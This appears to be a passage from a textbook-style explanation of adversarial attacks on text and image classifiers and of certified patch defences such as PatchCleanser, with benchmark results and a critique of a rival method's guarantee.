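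A film review classifier might add up word weights and label a review positive if the total is above zero. In "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", if "thin" has a weight of −1, "superb" 1.8 and the other words 0, the total is 0.8. Replacing "superb" with "good", which has a weight of 0.7, lowers the total to −0.3 and changes the label. If the only permitted replacement were "excellent", with a weight of 1.7, the total would be 0.7 and the label would stay positive, even though the decision boundary is the same.

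The sorting rule for sparse attacks on a linear score still works here. For each position, the attacker finds the permitted word that lowers the score most, then makes these replacements in order, starting with the one that lowers it most. Modern text classifiers also use word order and context, so the effect of one replacement can depend on another.

Discrete inputs make exhaustive search easier because the permitted changes can be listed. A 20-word review with ten permitted replacements per word has 200 one-word changes, 19,000 two-word changes and 1.14 million three-word changes. Checking them all proves whether any attack of up to three words exists using those replacements. Randomised ablation can also certify robustness for text.

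Keeping the true label the same is harder when changing words than when changing pixels. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a review's meaning, and with it the true label. Choosing replacements from lists of synonyms helps, but "good" is weaker praise than "superb", and a reader has to judge whether the revised review is still positive. An attack's success rate therefore depends on the replacement lists as well as on the classifier.

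### Certified defences against patches

A patch is easier to defend against than the same number of scattered pixels because one mask can cover all of it. The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know where the patch is. PatchCleanser solves this with a set of overlapping masks. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, it uses a grid of 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide, so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. The procedure is:

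1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask applied. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and apply every mask in the set on top of it. If all these two-mask copies give the same minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues prove that if the network correctly classifies the original image under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the result. Using 36 masks means checking 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself.

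The proof relies on the mask that hides the patch, which gives the correct label in the first round. The copies therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority label fails the second round, because adding the hiding mask removes the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the copy with the hiding mask is in the minority, and all its second-round copies are free of the patch and labeled correctly. The procedure therefore returns the correct label. These 666 checks cover all 37,249 patch positions and any patch content, including values far outside the normal pixel range.

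*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to GTSRB, a dataset of photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign. The table combines these results with those of Xiang and colleagues.

| Dataset and defence | Patch, share of image | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
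| ImageNet, best earlier defence | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet, PatchCleanser with ResNet | 2% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet, PatchCleanser with vision transformer | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser with vision transformer | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| Road signs, PatchCleanser with ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| Road signs, PatchCleanser with ResNet-50, mask-aware training | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

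Certification depends on whether the rest of the image is enough to identify the class. With this defence, the transformer does better than the ResNet on ImageNet, even though one square can influence all the others. Road signs are difficult because a small symbol carries most of the evidence for their class. On a smaller network with ordinary training, a mask at the edge of the image caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks caused one of 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit images was certified, because a mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

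Saxena and colleagues trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. This training explains most of the rise from 4.8% to 60.0%, but the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of their method because PatchCleanser is normally used with networks trained on randomly masked images, and the 4.8% network had no such training. The results also come from 2,000 test images and one training run per network. Against actual digital patches, accuracy with the defence was 74.6% after ordinary training and 85.7% after mask-aware training. Those patches targeted the undefended network, so the certified 60.0% is the safer figure for an attacker who knows about the defence.

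PatchCleanser also needs an upper limit on the patch's size in advance. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64 by 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 by 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. When the patch could be any rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, instead of only a square, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8% on a sample of 500 images. With two separate 1% patches, it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one 2% patch. In the most accurate setting, classifying one image took about 0.67 seconds. A faster setting with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

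Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, claim a higher certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, with only one round of masking. Their masks cover every patch position six times. If the predictions on the masked copies differ and some label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

As described, this rule doesn't seem to guarantee the correct result. Suppose the model correctly labels the six copies that hide the patch and one copy that doesn't, but gives all the others the same wrong label. The correct label then appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and the defence returns the wrong majority label. Correct predictions on masked copies of the original image can't rule this out, because none of those copies contains the patch. Xiang and colleagues measured a similar 74.3% for an older one-round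 defence that only detects attacks, which is an easier task. The 75.5% claim therefore needs checking.

By Lyu and colleagues' formula, their ImageNet setting also needs 1,176 masked copies, more than the 666 combinations that PatchCleanser checks for a certificate. The number of copies in their single round grows more slowly with the number of masks, but they start with a much larger set of masks.

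*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's masking certificates to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. PatchCleanser's certificate requires an unaltered image and its true label, which a deployed system doesn't have. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this problem and claims to be the first masking defence to certify recovery of the correct label from an image that may already contain a patch.
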